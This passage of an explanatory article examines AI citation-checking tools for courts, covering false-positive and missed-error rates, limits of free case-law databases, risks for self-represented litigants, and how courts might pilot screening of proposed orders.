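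The tool in the example would still save time. At a minute each, looking up the 115 flagged citations would take less than two hours, compared with nearly 17 for all 1,000. But if a court treated a flag as proof of an error and automatically rejected every flagged filing, it would turn away many people whose citations were correct.

### Who can read the case law

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers often charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free, but it does not show whether later courts have overruled a decision. A checker that relies on it can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that the case is still good law.

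The page numbers missing from free copies mostly come from commercial publishers. Even a better model could not check a page number that its copy lacks, which probably explains much of the poor result for pincites.

In Canada, anyone can check a citation on CanLII for free. But when Liu and colleagues wrote about it, CanLII did not allow automated access, so free checking software could not use it. Software can query CourtListener, but that collection has gaps, which cause the software to flag real citations. A court that wants both people and software to check citations needs a complete collection that both can use.

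Florida's certificate rule applies equally to a law firm with Westlaw and to a tenant with a free chatbot, but the tenant may be unable to check whether her citations are genuine. Liu and colleagues warn that litigants without lawyers may stop using AI altogether if they face large sanctions and have no reliable way to verify its output. They recommend that courts explain the risk in their guides for these litigants and offer them tools for checking.

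### Citations that the software passes

In the example with 20 false citations, the tool passes 885 citations, and only about three of them are false. If a clerk opened 100 of the 885 at random, she would have about a 30% chance of finding a false one. After a few weeks of finding nothing, she could reasonably conclude that checking them is a waste of time. The law students in Los Angeles accepted some of their assistant's mistakes after much less practice.

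The errors that screening misses are also the hardest to notice. In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 caught all the invented cases and name mismatches, so everything it missed was a wrong page, an altered quotation or a misdescribed holding. A clerk who relies on it would be much better protected against invented cases like *Varghese* than against a brief like Heather Hersh's. She might even be less sceptical of a misleading citation because the software didn't flag it.

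The software could reduce this risk by reporting what it did for each citation, so that a clerk can tell whether it only found the source in the database or also opened it and compared it with the claim. It should also mark any citation it never reached, since GPT-5 sometimes stopped early. A court could plant a few false citations among those the software has passed and record how many its clerks notice.

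### Use in courts

No court appears to have published results from software that screens incoming filings for false citations. The vendor eCourtDate sells one such product. According to its *AI Detection* page, a person confirms or dismisses every flag and the software logs each decision. Judge Wingate's clerks had citation-checking software, but nobody has established whether they ran it on the order that cited *Cousins*.

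Liu and colleagues suggest screening documents at or before filing. A court's website could show filers which citations it cannot find, and they could then correct them or attach copies. Filers, who chose the citations, would then do most of the work of resolving false alarms. The screening would also warn self-represented litigants before they risk a fine.

But a filer could also keep asking a chatbot for replacement citations until the website stops flagging them. The Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to fix his false quotations did something similar, and The Straits Times reports that he believed the result was accurate. If the website only checks whether cases exist, the filer would then replace invented cases with real ones that do not support the argument.

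Proposed orders would be a good place to start screening. Courts receive fewer of them than briefs, and many cite only a few cases. This was true of the orders in *Shahid* and the San Diego dog case, where a simple lookup would have caught the errors.

A court that tried this could use its log of confirmed and dismissed flags to calculate how often the software's flags were correct. To estimate how many errors the software missed, someone would also have to read the decisions cited in a random sample of the orders it had cleared.
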